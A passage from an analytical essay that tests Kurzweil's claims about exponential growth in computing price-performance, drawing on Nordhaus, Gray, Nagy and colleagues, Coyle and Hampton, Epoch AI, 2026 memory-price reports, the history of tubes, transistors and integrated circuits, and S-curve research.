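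Lower precision explains only part of the recent growth. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) found that performance in a fixed 16-bit format still rose by 36 percent a year, and the 32-bit trend was similar. Shorter formats and tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for neural network arithmetic, brought further gains.

Those further gains can be large. Suppose that chips improve by 36 percent a year at fixed precision, while buyers also switch to numbers half as long every three years, and each switch doubles the speed. Measured growth would then be about 71 percent a year, and the doubling time would fall from 2.3 years to 1.3. More than two fifths of the growth, measured in doublings, would come from shorter numbers.

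Using 4-bit numbers brings a real gain for a neural network that works equally well with them, because the user gets the same result for less money, but no gain for a physics simulation that needs 64 bits. Like the card rate of Hollerith's tabulator, the 4-bit rating describes the machine well only for the work it suits. It is also a poor basis for projection, because going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings and only two more are possible before a number consists of a single bit.

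### A law with several definitions

Moore's law has a similar problem. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi complained that people had stretched it far beyond Moore's assumptions, from a statement about the cheapest way to manufacture chips to claims about processor performance, then the economics of computing and even social development. In *The Pessimist*, Arnold Kling notes that Tuomi distinguishes several formulations, one of which is that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months.

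Even careful authors have misstated Moore's law. Nordhaus wrote that Moore had observed a doubling of transistors per square inch and later forecast a doubling every 18 months. But Moore counted components per chip, and his revised forecast was a doubling about every two years. Over thirty years, doubling every 18 months gives 32 times as much growth as doubling every two years. Kurzweil has described the law as a halving of the area of a transistor, which is another measure again.

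If a law has several definitions, its defenders can always point to whichever quantity is still growing. This is harder to do with price-performance, which at least specifies a cost and an output. But authors can still change what counts as a computation, as Kurzweil did when he switched to the simpler calculations of a neural network for his projections.

### How much the errors matter

The usual reply is that the growth is so large that errors hardly matter. Nordhaus says this about errors of 10 or 20 percent in individual costs, and in the draft he calls this area of economics "a one-digit science". A trillionfold improvement is about 40 doublings, and an error by a factor of three at one end changes that number by less than two. No plausible correction to the tabulator's rating would eliminate the growth since 1890.

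The growth rate is more sensitive, because the choice of machines can introduce errors much larger than a factor of three. Within the same table, and counting hardware only, price-performance doubled every 1.9 years from the IBM tabulator of 1919 to the Dell PC of 2002, but every 2.5 years if the starting point is the Victor adding machine, also of 1919.

Over shorter periods the uncertainty can be as large as the growth. Moravec credited the calculators of 1940 with a thousand times the speed of hand calculation, or about ten doublings. Nordhaus put the best machines before the Second World War at 10 to 100 times, or three to seven doublings. Both estimates have machines outpacing hand calculation, but the early record is too uncertain to show how steadily they improved.

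## Whether the record since 1890 is a single exponential

Kurzweil's second premise is that price-performance grew at least exponentially throughout the century. If it instead stayed flat for decades and then suddenly began to rise, or if its growth sped up and slowed down from decade to decade, a single curve through all the machines averages very different periods, and its slope is a weaker guide to the next decade.

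### A flat half-century and a sudden start

Nordhaus tested the premise directly with a regression on 235 machines. He fitted a line to the logarithm of the real cost of a computation and allowed its slope to change in 1945 and every ten years afterwards. The slope of each segment gives the rate at which the cost fell in that period.

Before 1945, the cost of computing fell by 0.6 percent a year, with a standard error of one percentage point, so the true rate may well have been zero. In the following decade it fell at a logarithmic rate of 45 percent a year, so a dollar bought 57 percent more computing each year, or twice as much every year and a half. Nordhaus also found that a single break fits the data best in 1944, although the years around it fit almost as well.

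Kurzweil reported a doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, or about 13 doublings. Nordhaus's rates for the same years give fewer than four, nearly all after 1945. The two estimates of total growth differ by a factor of almost 900.

Nordhaus's prewar figures are poor, but their errors are probably too small to explain the slow growth they show. A doubling every three years would have multiplied price-performance more than 3,000-fold between 1910 and 1945, while estimates for a single early machine differ by a factor of about three. His index includes operators' wages, but speed alone also grew slowly. The median machine of 1900 to 1939 was less than three times as fast as that of the late nineteenth century.

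Jurvetson's point that the Depression and the world wars did not affect the trend is much weaker if there was hardly any trend before 1944. The Depression would then have had little growth to disrupt, and rapid growth would have begun during a world war.

Growth after the war was fast but uneven. The doubling time rose from 1.5 years in 1945–1955 to 3.2 years in 1975–1985, then dropped to 0.9 years in 1985–1995. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period or date it securely, since a comparison of each decade's median machines puts its start in the 1960s. Only the changes of 1945 and 1985 stand out clearly from the noise, so one could also describe the years between them as a single steady trend. A double exponential requires doubling times to keep shrinking, and they do not under either description. Kurzweil's estimate of one doubling per year was about right for the late 1990s, but he was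 writing in 2001, sixteen years into the fastest period in the record.

### Gray's three curves and the doubtful early record

In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?*, the computer scientist Jim Gray (1999) plotted much of the same history, with Moravec as one of his sources. He multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each operation and divided by the price of the system. He saw three growth curves, with this measure doubling every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year since 1985.

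Gray's first break comes more than a decade after Nordhaus's, but the two accounts agree more closely than this suggests. Averaged over 1890 to 1960, Nordhaus's rates also give a doubling every seven years, because 55 years of almost no growth and 15 years of very fast growth add up to about ten doublings. The seven-year average is correct, but it may not describe any single decade in the period.

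Both men also place a break in the trend at about 1985. Gray attributed the yearly doubling since then to hardware that improved by 60 percent a year and software that improved by 40 percent. At 60 percent a year, doubling takes about 18 months, so some of the speed-up may not belong in a record of hardware.

AI Impacts compared several data sets and called growth before the 1940s "ambiguous and small". One of these sets, which Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber used in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, shows price-performance rising about 250-fold in 48 years, a doubling every six years. An earlier version of Nordhaus's study shows it falling. The data sets that show clear prewar growth all draw on Moravec's ratings of early machines, yet people using them have calculated doubling times ranging from three to seven years.

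The table converts these readings to ordinary yearly growth in the computing that a dollar buys.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years | Nordhaus |
| 48 years before the 1940s | 12% | 6 years | AI Impacts, from Muehlhauser and Rieber's data |
| 1890–1960 | 10% | 7 years | Gray |
| 1910–1950 | 26% | 3 years | Kurzweil, 2001 |
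| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years | Nordhaus |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years | Nordhaus |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years | Nordhaus |
| 1955–1985 | 35% | 2.3 years | Gray |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years | Nordhaus |
| 1985–1999 | 100% | 1 year | Gray |

Sandberg and Bostrom also found slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s, according to AI Impacts, though they and Nordhaus both used performance data that John McCallum collected. The growth rate they found also varies with the kind of computation. Their 20-month doubling time is for instructions per second per dollar. For floating-point operations, which are arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, it was 2.3 years. Over sixty years, the difference is almost ten doublings.

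### Six series of records

Nordhaus chose in advance the points where his trend line could change slope, and Gray seems to have identified his curves by eye. Such choices can introduce bias, because dividing the data in different ways can support many different stories. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, used a statistical test instead. They took six series that Koh and Magee had collected, covering data storage, bandwidth and calculations per second, each in absolute terms and relative to cost. Five of the six begin in the nineteenth century. Each series includes only devices that outperformed everything before them.

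The test starts from a family of curves named after the statisticians Box and Cox, in which a single number, λ, sets the shape:

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ).

Here y is performance in year t, while α and β set its level and pace. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes the ordinary exponential exp(α + βt). A positive λ gives slower growth than that, and a negative λ gives faster growth. The doubling time at any moment is approximately

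T(t) = ln 2 × [1 + λ(α + βt)] / β,

which changes by λ × ln 2 years every year. With λ = −0.1, for example, the doubling time shrinks by about 0.07 years each year, and so goes from seven years to zero in about a century. At zero, performance would be infinite. A curve with a negative λ, which Nagy and colleagues call hyperbolic, must therefore fail at some point before that date.

Growth was exponential if λ is zero. The test for this allows for errors that persist from one year to the next. A record stands until another machine beats it, so a series that is above its trend this year will probably be above it next year too. Ignoring this would count the same deviation several times and make the test too likely to find curvature.

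In all six series, λ was below zero by a statistically significant margin, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the simple exponential each time in favour of growth with shrinking doubling times. This is the best statistical support for the words "at least exponentially" in Kurzweil's premise, and it comes from researchers who set out to test the idea rather than promote it.

It does not establish a double exponential, however. Nagy and colleagues also fitted one of those, with the formula

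log y(t) = ζ + exp(η + θt),

and a two-piece exponential with a single trend break, whose date they let the data choose. The two-piece curve also beat the simple exponential in all six series.

The candidates were compared using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises every extra adjustable number. The two-piece exponential has six adjustable numbers, counting two that describe the errors, while the hyperbola and the double exponential have five each. The two-piece curve scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to support a ranking.

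An invented example shows why past data cannot distinguish these curves. Suppose that price-performance doubled every two years in 1975 and every year in 2000. A two-piece exponential can produce this with a break in 1990, a double exponential by doubling its growth rate over the 25 years, and a hyperbola by shortening its doubling time by 0.04 years each year. All three give about 17 to 18 doublings from 1975 to 2000. If the curves meet in 2000, they differ by at most a factor of about three over those 25 years, which the scatter among machines can easily hide. The next table shows how much each would grow after 2000.

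| Growth from 2000 to | Two-piece exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,000-fold | 3,000-fold | 7,000-fold |
| 2020 | 1 million-fold | 110 million-fold | 1.3 trillion-fold |
| 2025 | 34 million-fold | 72 billion-fold | infinite |

The data are not enough to choose between the curves, but a theory of why performance improves might help. Nagy and colleagues sketched a theory in which each innovation has to wait until the last of many independent requirements is met. Performance then follows a curve from the Box-Cox family. Depending on how the waiting times vary, this growth can be exponential, faster or slower, so the theory doesn't settle which curve is right.

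They were cautious about forecasting from any of these fits. They noted that the two-piece exponential would probably predict badly, because someone who accepts one change of trend has no reason to rule out another.

### Slower growth since about 2005

Another change appears in the data on twenty-first-century processors. Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*. They matched the release prices of ordinary processors (CPUs) to their scores on the SPEC benchmarks and fitted a line that could bend in 2005 and 2015.

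Averaged over four benchmarks, the computing that a dollar bought doubled every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005, every 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015, and every 21 years from 2015 to 2022. Coyle and Hampton state their rates as base-10 logarithms, so they look much smaller than Nordhaus's. Their 19.5 percent a year for 2000–2005 equals ordinary growth of 57 percent. They conclude that progress began to slow only in the mid-2010s, but by their own figures the rate for CPUs had already more than halved after 2005.

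The 21-year figure probably overstates the slowdown. One of the four benchmarks, which times single floating-point tasks, shows costs rising by about 15 percent a year after 2015. Without it, the average doubling time is about eight years. The two benchmarks that measure how many tasks a machine completes in a given time, and so fully count the work of chips with several processor cores, show doubling times of six to seven years. The sample is also mostly high-end servers rather than home computers or phones. Shortages during the pandemic raised prices from 2020, although the slowdown had begun before that. Even so, none of the four benchmarks shows growth after 2015 close to the earlier pace.

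Graphics chips did better. Epoch AI fitted a single growth rate to 470 models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that their price-performance doubled every 2.5 years. Coyle and Hampton allowed the rate to change in 2015 and found that the same chips' price-performance doubled every 2.1 years before then and every 3.7 years afterward, a slowdown that the single rate did not show.

The doubling time also depended on which chips were counted. When Epoch AI kept only the best-value chip of each month, it rose to almost three years. Among chips that researchers used for machine learning, it was about two years, but Epoch AI suspects that laboratories had simply begun to buy better chips.

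How much growth in computing slowed overall depends on how much computing moved to graphics chips, which nobody has measured well. Coyle and Hampton calculated the combined doubling time after 2015 under three assumptions. It was about 16 years if graphics chips made up 5 percent of the mix by 2022, about five years if they made up 45 percent, as the trend among leading supercomputers suggests, and 3.6 years if they made up 50 percent.

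| Period | Hardware | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | CPUs | 57% | 1.5 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs | 23% | 3.4 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs | 3% | 21 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2006–2015 | graphics chips | 39% | 2.1 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | graphics chips | 21% | 3.7 years | Coyle and Hampton |
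| 2006–2021 | graphics chips | 33% | 2.5 years | Epoch AI |
| 2011–2017 | cheapest hardware available | 15–26% | 3–5 years | AI Impacts |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips, weighted by spending | 49% | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |

People living through a slowdown can easily miss it. In 2014, Muehlhauser and Rieber listed several trends that had already faltered. Processor clock speeds had stopped rising exponentially in 2004, and memory per dollar was growing more slowly than before. But they judged that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially. A year later, AI Impacts thought the same data bent sharply downward in the last few years.

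Kurzweil's 2024 figure for roughly this period is a doubling every 16 months, much faster than any of these. He finds an 11,200-fold gain over 18 years, whereas graphics chips improving at Epoch AI's rate would have gained about 160-fold. Part of the difference probably comes from switching between types of chip. A buyer who moved from a CPU to a graphics chip and then to a specialised AI chip gained something at each step, on top of the progress within each type. Such gains last only as long as there are better-suited designs to switch to.

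### AI chips since 2023

The newest figures, from Epoch AI, show faster growth again. They cover 24 kinds of AI chip sold from 2023 to 2025 and give an estimate of 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent.

Most of this growth came with the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2024 delivered 23 percent more computing per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 delivered 91 percent more than those bought in 2024. Two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, went from no sales in the third quarter of 2024 to almost 80 percent of spending at the end of 2025. Over the three years, computing per dollar on Nvidia's older H100 improved by only about 25 percent. The series mostly reflects one change of product generation, and the fitted rate would be quite different if the series had ended a year earlier.

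The acceleration that Kurzweil reported has not continued. If doubling times had kept shrinking from one year in 2001, they would now be well under a year. Even the fast end of Epoch AI's range, a doubling every 1.4 years, is slower than his 2001 rate. The recent pace is closer to that of 1945 to 1980, when price-performance doubled about every 1.9 years by Nordhaus's figures. The yearly doubling since mid-2024 is the best evidence for continued acceleration, but it covers only eighteen months and a single product change, which is a poor basis for a trend. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, provides no evidence yet, because Nvidia had only recently begun shipping it and had recorded no sales by July 2026, according to Epoch AI.

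### Memory prices in 2026

Buyers need memory as well as processors, and memory has recently become far more expensive. Contract prices for conventional DRAM, the working memory of most computers, rose by 45 to 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reported that the research firm TrendForce expected them to rise another 55 to 60 percent the next quarter, as manufacturers shifted production towards AI servers. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reported that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4 percent. Revenue per unit shipped was therefore about four and a half times as high as a year earlier.

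The effect on price-performance depends on how much of a computer's price is memory. If memory made up a fifth of the price and then became 4.5 times as expensive, the computer would cost 70 percent more, and each dollar would buy about 41 percent less computing. That would cancel about 16 months of progress at the recent rate. The share is much higher for large cloud companies. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take 47 percent of their capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027.

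Epoch AI's price-performance series misses this because it ends in 2025 and uses the price of the chip module rather than the complete server. A series that included complete server prices in 2026 could well show a much smaller gain, or even a fall.

Prices may fall when new factories open, since a shortage is not a technical limit, but forecasters do not expect this soon. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) forecasts a further rise of 10 to 15 percent in DRAM prices in the last quarter of 2026. TrendForce's forecasts for 2027, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), show prices rising more slowly each quarter but not falling.

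The 2011 floods in Thailand are a precedent for a shock with lasting effects. They destroyed hard drive factories after about 30 years of exponentially falling storage prices. Muehlhauser and Rieber observed in 2014 that prices had risen for a while and then stayed fairly flat.

Growth in DRAM chip capacity had also been slowing for technical reasons long before the present shortage. Manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of a chip every three years for two decades, then only doubled it every two years from 1998, and doubled it just once between 2006 and 2010. Processors and memory can follow quite different curves, and an index of calculations per second covers only processors.

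### Total computing capacity

Total AI computing capacity is growing faster than price-performance, but its growth has also slowed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold had recently been rising 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It saw signs of further slowing since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The installed total, which includes chips from earlier years, tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

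Capacity can also grow at different rates for different kinds of work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. For running agents, then, recent hardware has improved faster than its peak arithmetic speed, and so has the value buyers get for their money.

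Spending and price-performance do not rise together. According to Epoch AI's sales figures, spending on AI chips roughly tripled from 2023 to 2024, and the computing power sold rose about 3.8-fold. From 2024 to 2025, spending rose by only about 63 percent, but the computing power sold still tripled because each dollar bought much more. At the 2024 rate of improvement, price-performance would have taken more than three years to double. Mistaking that year's growth in computing power sold for growth in price-performance would have given a doubling time of six months and suggested that Kurzweil's acceleration had resumed.

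## How each technology replaced the one before

Kurzweil's third premise is that each computing technology improves quickly, levels off near its limits, and is then replaced by another that is ready. The four changes of technology since 1890 mostly did not follow this pattern. The new device usually arrived while the old one was still improving, and it succeeded because it was faster, used less power or was easier to assemble in large numbers.

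Successors that arrived before the old technology stalled kept growth going, but they don't show that successors also arrive when a technology does stall. This makes the history a weaker guide to what will happen after silicon.

| Change | New device first worked | First calculating machine based on it | Who paid early on | Was the old device still improving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical parts to relays | 1830s | 1939 | a telephone company | slowly at best |
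| Relays to vacuum tubes | 1900s | 1942 | a college, then the US Army | yes |
| Vacuum tubes to transistors | 1947 | 1953 | a university, then the US Air Force | yes |
| Transistors to integrated circuits | 1958 | 1961 | the US Air Force and NASA | yes, but wiring had become the main obstacle |

### Relays and vacuum tubes

An electromechanical counter must move a dial or a wheel at every step, which limits its speed. Relays also have moving parts, but they made it possible to automate a whole calculation. According to WikiChip's *Vacuum tube computer*, relays were slow, but they were cheap because the telephone system already used them widely. Bell Telephone Laboratories, which built the 1939 relay calculator for its own engineers, belonged to the telephone company AT&T.

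Relay computers did not displace the older electromechanical machines, which appear in Nordhaus's data from 1902 to 1950, six years after the last relay computer. Even an abacus could still beat an electric calculator at addition. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese champion took an average of 75 seconds to add columns of numbers on an abacus, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan took 120 seconds. Price-performance had barely risen before the trend break of the mid-1940s, so electromechanical calculators show no sign of the steep middle part of an S-curve or of the levelling off that follows it.

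Vacuum-tube computers appeared only a few years after relay computers. Tubes switched about a thousand times faster than relays, and the Atanasoff-Berry Computer, which contained about 300 tubes, passed its tests in 1942, according to JMU Libraries' *Vacuum Tubes* (2023). ENIAC, completed in 1945, had more than 18,000. The US Army paid for ENIAC to calculate artillery tables, and the military later bought tube computers for its air-defence system, SAGE.

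Relay machines were still getting larger when vacuum tubes began to replace them. In 1946 Bell Labs finished one with about 9,000 relays, 20 times as many as in its 1939 calculator. Tubes were less reliable than relays because they ran hot and often burned out, but users accepted this in exchange for much higher speed.

Relays and tubes also worked together. IBM's 604 calculator of 1948 used tubes to switch relays and to power the electromagnets that punched holes in cards (*Powering up a module from the IBM 604*, 2026). Such mixed machines make it hard to say when one technology replaced another.

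### Why transistors replaced tubes

Kurzweil's favourite example is the vacuum tube, which he says engineers shrank until it could no longer hold a vacuum (Kurzweil, 2006).

The dates do not support this account. Physicists invented the transistor in 1947, only two years after ENIAC's completion, when tube computers had hardly begun to develop. A team at Manchester University demonstrated a prototype transistor computer in November 1953, according to the Computer History Museum's *1953*, and all new designs used transistors by 1960. Meanwhile, tube computers were improving fast. In Nordhaus's data, which contain no transistor computers before 1956, price-performance doubled every year and a half between 1945 and 1955.

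Manufacturers kept shrinking vacuum tubes after computers began using transistors. Radio-Electronics' *Tiny Tube Steals Transistor's Thunder* (1958) presented a new miniature tube from General Electric as a rival to the transistor. RCA (1959) announced the nuvistor, a thimble-sized tube with a metal and ceramic shell instead of a glass one. RCA expected to make even smaller tubes that would need a twentieth of the power of conventional ones, and said that the vacuum tube "has not yet approached its theoretical limitations". Tube makers continued to introduce new devices into the 1970s, according to Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular*.

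RCA was advertising a product, and had already published a brochure for its own transistor computer, the RCA 501, in 1958, so its forecast deserves some suspicion. But how RCA made the nuvistor is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's explanation. *Nuvistor* (Steckler, 1959) describes an oven that pumped the air down to a billionth of an atmosphere at about 1,600 °F (870 °C), hot enough to melt glass. The heat drove leftover gas out of the parts before a ring of metal melted and sealed the tube. Larger, ordinary tubes contain a getter, a reactive coating that absorbs remaining gas, but the nuvistor kept a good vacuum without one.

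Heat was a more serious obstacle, because a small tube has little surface for shedding the heat from its electrode. Steckler called this the major problem in the high-power version of the nuvistor, which had to conduct heat through its ceramic wall into a metal heat sink.

The power consumption of tubes had not reached a firm limit either. In mid-1950s advertisements cited in *Subminiature tubes in computers* (Ciardiello, 2020), the manufacturer Raytheon compared tubes for computers. To store 1,000 bits, ordinary miniature tubes needed about 4,700 watts, while 2,000 of Raytheon's fast subminiature tubes needed only 113.5 watts. TRADIC, the transistor computer that Bell Labs built for the US Air Force in 1954, used less than 100 watts for some 700 transistors and over 10,000 diodes.

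Such tubes would not have taken up much more space than transistors. Ciardiello held a subminiature tube against a circuit board from a 1960s transistor computer and judged that the overall volume could have been about the same. But he could confirm only one digital computer with subminiature tubes of any kind, an aircraft computer with 481 of them, and those tubes saved space but little power. He suspects that high prices and low speed discouraged makers of large computers from using them.

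Reliability was probably a harder limit than size. If *N* tubes each last *L* hours on average, and the machine stops when any one of them fails, the average time between failures is roughly

*L* / *N*.

Raytheon claimed that its most reliable tubes lasted 56,000 hours. Ciardiello calculated that a computer with 2,300 of them would still break down about once a day, even if nothing else failed. RCA hoped its nuvistor tubes would last tens or even hundreds of thousands of hours. If each tube lasted 100,000 hours, the same computer would run for less than two days between failures. A computer with a million tubes would fail about once an hour, even if each tube lasted a million hours.

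Kurzweil is therefore right that tubes could not have continued the trend for long. But engineers replaced tubes before the technology reached that limit, mainly because the transistor did the same job without a heater and lasted longer, rather than because of a poor vacuum.

The change from tubes to transistors was gradual at first. Computers used other semiconductors before they used transistors, and the SEAC computer of 1950 combined 10,500 germanium diodes with 747 tubes. For some time, the early transistor computers served customers with special needs. An airborne version of TRADIC helped with navigation and bombing in a military aircraft, where low weight and power consumption justified a high price. Once transistors were good enough for general use, commercial computers adopted them quickly. According to the Computer History Museum, IBM replaced its 709, a tube computer, with the transistorised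 7090 after only one year.

### The wiring problem

Transistors made it practical to design machines with far more parts, which created a different obstacle. Charles Phipps (2008) recalled in a talk at Texas Instruments that by the mid-1950s engineers were considering equipment with thousands of circuits, which someone would have to assemble and connect. Jack Morton of Bell Labs called this problem the "tyranny of numbers".

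Faulty connections became a severe problem as machines grew. Suppose, for illustration, that one soldered joint in 100,000 is faulty. A machine with 10,000 joints has about a 90 percent chance of having no faulty joints. With 100,000 joints the chance falls to 37 percent, and with a million it is about 1 in 22,000. Better transistors would not have helped, because the faults were in the connections between them.

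The transistor itself was still improving. Texas Instruments did not reach its goal of a $2.50 transistor until 1963, according to History of Computer Communications. Moravec gives a price of $1 for 1960, so the two figures probably refer to different types of transistor.

The change from separate, hand-soldered parts to integrated circuits best fits Kurzweil's idea that an approaching limit creates pressure to find a successor. By 1958, soldering parts by hand left little room for progress, and IEEE Spectrum says the solution came just when the industry needed it. Engineers at RCA, IBM, Bell Labs and a Japanese government laboratory had built or patented partly integrated devices, according to the Computer History Museum's *1958*, while Dudley Buck at MIT developed an integrated superconducting switch. None of these solved the general problem. On September 12, 1958, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments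 tested a circuit with a transistor, a capacitor and resistors that he had made from germanium.

But the idea of an integrated circuit was almost ten years old. In 1949, Werner Jacobi of the German company Siemens filed a patent for five transistors on a common base, intended for a cheap hearing aid. According to Hackaday's *How the Integrated Circuit Came to Be* (2017), the patent led to no commercial product. Geoffrey Dummer proposed an integrated circuit in Britain in 1952, but the military saw no use for it and industry would not invest.

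The American military paid for early integrated circuits. The Computer History Museum's *The Integrated Circuit* describes the Cold War demand for electronics that were more complex but also smaller, lighter and more reliable. The US Army also backed a rival approach, Micro-Modules, which Kilby had worked on and disliked. Texas Instruments delivered a small computer made of integrated circuits to the US Air Force in 1961, and much larger orders soon followed for the Minuteman II missile and NASA's Apollo spacecraft. Replacing an older technology therefore took both a need for a successor and a buyer willing to pay for it before it was cheap.

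People who recognised the problem could still miss the solution. In *How Bell Labs Missed the Microchip*, Riordan (2006) writes that Morton failed to see the potential of microchips, and that this badly hurt AT&T. His mistake is a reason to be careful when experts dismiss a candidate to replace silicon, though many of the candidates that experts dismissed in the 1950s did fail.

### What counts as a new paradigm

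The number of successful changes depends on what counts as a new technology. Kurzweil names his paradigms after their switches, but integrated circuits use the same kind of switch as the transistor computers before them. Relays and Hollerith's dial counters also share a mechanism, an electromagnet that moves a metal arm. If a new paradigm requires a new way to switch a current, there have been only two changes since 1890, from moving metal to electrons in a vacuum, and then to electrons in a solid.

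Researchers who study innovation use broader definitions. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) group patents into one technology if they perform the same function using the same knowledge and scientific principles. Single transistors and integrated circuits share their physics, but making a chip also requires knowing how to pattern thousands of parts at once, so the two could be counted as one technology or two. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) describe a paradigm as a common platform on which scientists and engineers agree to do research. Integrated circuits count as a new paradigm under this definition, because engineers stopped working mainly on separate components and began to shrink whole circuits.

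The change from bipolar to CMOS chips is a difficult case that Kurzweil's list leaves out. In a bipolar transistor, a small current controls a larger one, and fast bipolar circuits draw power even when they are not switching. CMOS circuits use voltage-controlled transistors, arranged in complementary pairs so that current flows mainly when they switch. IBM built its mainframes from bipolar chips until the 1990s, by which time the largest needed water cooling. CMOS had meanwhile spread in products such as watches and calculators, where low power mattered more than speed. IBM's first CMOS mainframes were slower than its best bipolar ones, but within a few years later CMOS models were faster than those bipolar machines.

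These two transistors differ more physically than a single transistor does from the same transistor on a chip, so this change has at least as good a claim to be a new paradigm as the integrated circuit. It may be the best example of the pattern in premise 3, since bipolar chips were approaching a heat limit and CMOS was already on sale in a niche market. But the change to CMOS was easier than a change to carbon nanotubes would be, because the chips were still made of silicon and manufacturers could use much of what they already knew.

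The move from CPUs to graphics chips looks like a change of paradigm in the data, because CPUs improved more slowly after 2005 and graphics chips did better. But both use the same CMOS transistors, and a graphics chip only arranges them into many simple units that work in parallel. If a new arrangement counts as a new paradigm, growth could continue through another one without a successor to the silicon transistor.

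| Rule for counting | Changes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| New way of switching a current | moving metal to vacuum tubes to transistors | 2 |
| Kurzweil's chart from 1939 | relays to tubes to transistors to integrated circuits | 3 |
| Kurzweil's five paradigms since 1890 | the same three, plus electromechanical parts to relays | 4 |
| Kurzweil's five, plus later changes on silicon | the same four, plus bipolar to CMOS and CPU to GPU | 6 |
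| Nordhaus's seven stages | from calculation by hand to the microprocessor | 6 |

The last two rows agree only by coincidence. Two of Nordhaus's changes came before electrical computing, and he dates the last to 1971, with the microprocessor, although manufacturers had been building computers from integrated circuits for years by then. His "transistor" machines, which run to 1979, probably include some of those computers.

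Kurzweil's supporters have to apply whichever rule they choose to future technologies as well. If they exclude CMOS and graphics chips from the past paradigms, they cannot later count a redesigned silicon chip as the sixth. All these rules also count only the technologies that succeeded. They omit Micro-Modules, Buck's superconducting switch and the nuvistor, which were serious attempts to be the next technology. Those failures also affect what the number of past changes implies about the next one.

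### Tests of the S-curve

Premise 3 also assumes that each technology follows an S-curve. Researchers have tested this on other products, with mixed results. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), Clayton Christensen studied disk drives and distinguished new components from new architectures, or ways of combining components. Newcomers had an advantage over established firms in architecture but not in components.

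According to Singh and colleagues, Christensen also found that when a component stopped improving, it often did so at only one company. A company can therefore easily mistake the limit of its own methods for the limit of the technology. Singh and colleagues cite a similar result by Rebecca Henderson on the optical equipment that prints circuit patterns onto chips. The equipment's performance appeared to level off, but the plateau did not last.

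Sood and Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, tracked 14 technologies in four markets. They found that performance usually rose in irregular steps, with long periods of no improvement between sharp jumps, rather than along a single S-curve. Rival technologies could overtake each other more than once or not at all.

Sood and colleagues later turned this into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which uses a technology's age, its past steps and the number of competitors to predict how long it will stay at its current level and how large the next jump will be. They compared it with eight other models, including exponential growth and three kinds of S-curve, on 25 technologies in six markets. Step And Wait predicted better than the traditional models.

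They found that newer technologies improved faster than older ones, as Kurzweil would expect, but that where more technologies competed, each improved in smaller steps with longer waits between them. This is some evidence against his claim that pressure to find a successor helps it arrive on time, because a crowded field may spread money and researchers too thinly.

Singh and colleagues reviewed evidence from some 30 technologies and concluded instead that performance grows exponentially over the long run, with random variation, and that S-curves fit only short segments. The two groups disagree partly because they measure different things. Singh and colleagues follow the best performance in a broad field, so a plateau in one product disappears from the data as soon as another product beats it. Sood and colleagues follow narrower technologies, in which plateaus remain visible.

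If Singh and colleagues are right, premise 3 is wrong about single technologies, but this barely weakens the forecast, because a technology needs no successor while it keeps growing exponentially. The reason to expect silicon's growth to end is the size of atoms, and past growth curves cannot reveal such a limit in advance. The irregular steps are a bigger problem for predicting when a technology will be replaced, because a plateau of several years may mean that the technology is exhausted or only that its next step is taking a while.

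### Modis's objection and the chain of S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis rejects the forecast for a more general reason. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he argued that every exponential in a real growth process is part of an S-curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, uses the standard S-curve,

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where *M* is the ceiling, *t₀* the year in which growth is halfway there, and *α* the steepness. Long before *t₀*, this is almost the same as the exponential M × e^(α(t − t₀)). Once growth has reached a fraction *p* of the ceiling, the exponential exceeds the S-curve by p / (1 − p). At 13 percent of the ceiling, the difference is 15 percent, which Modis takes as the point where the two can no longer be confused. The ceiling is then about seven times the current level.

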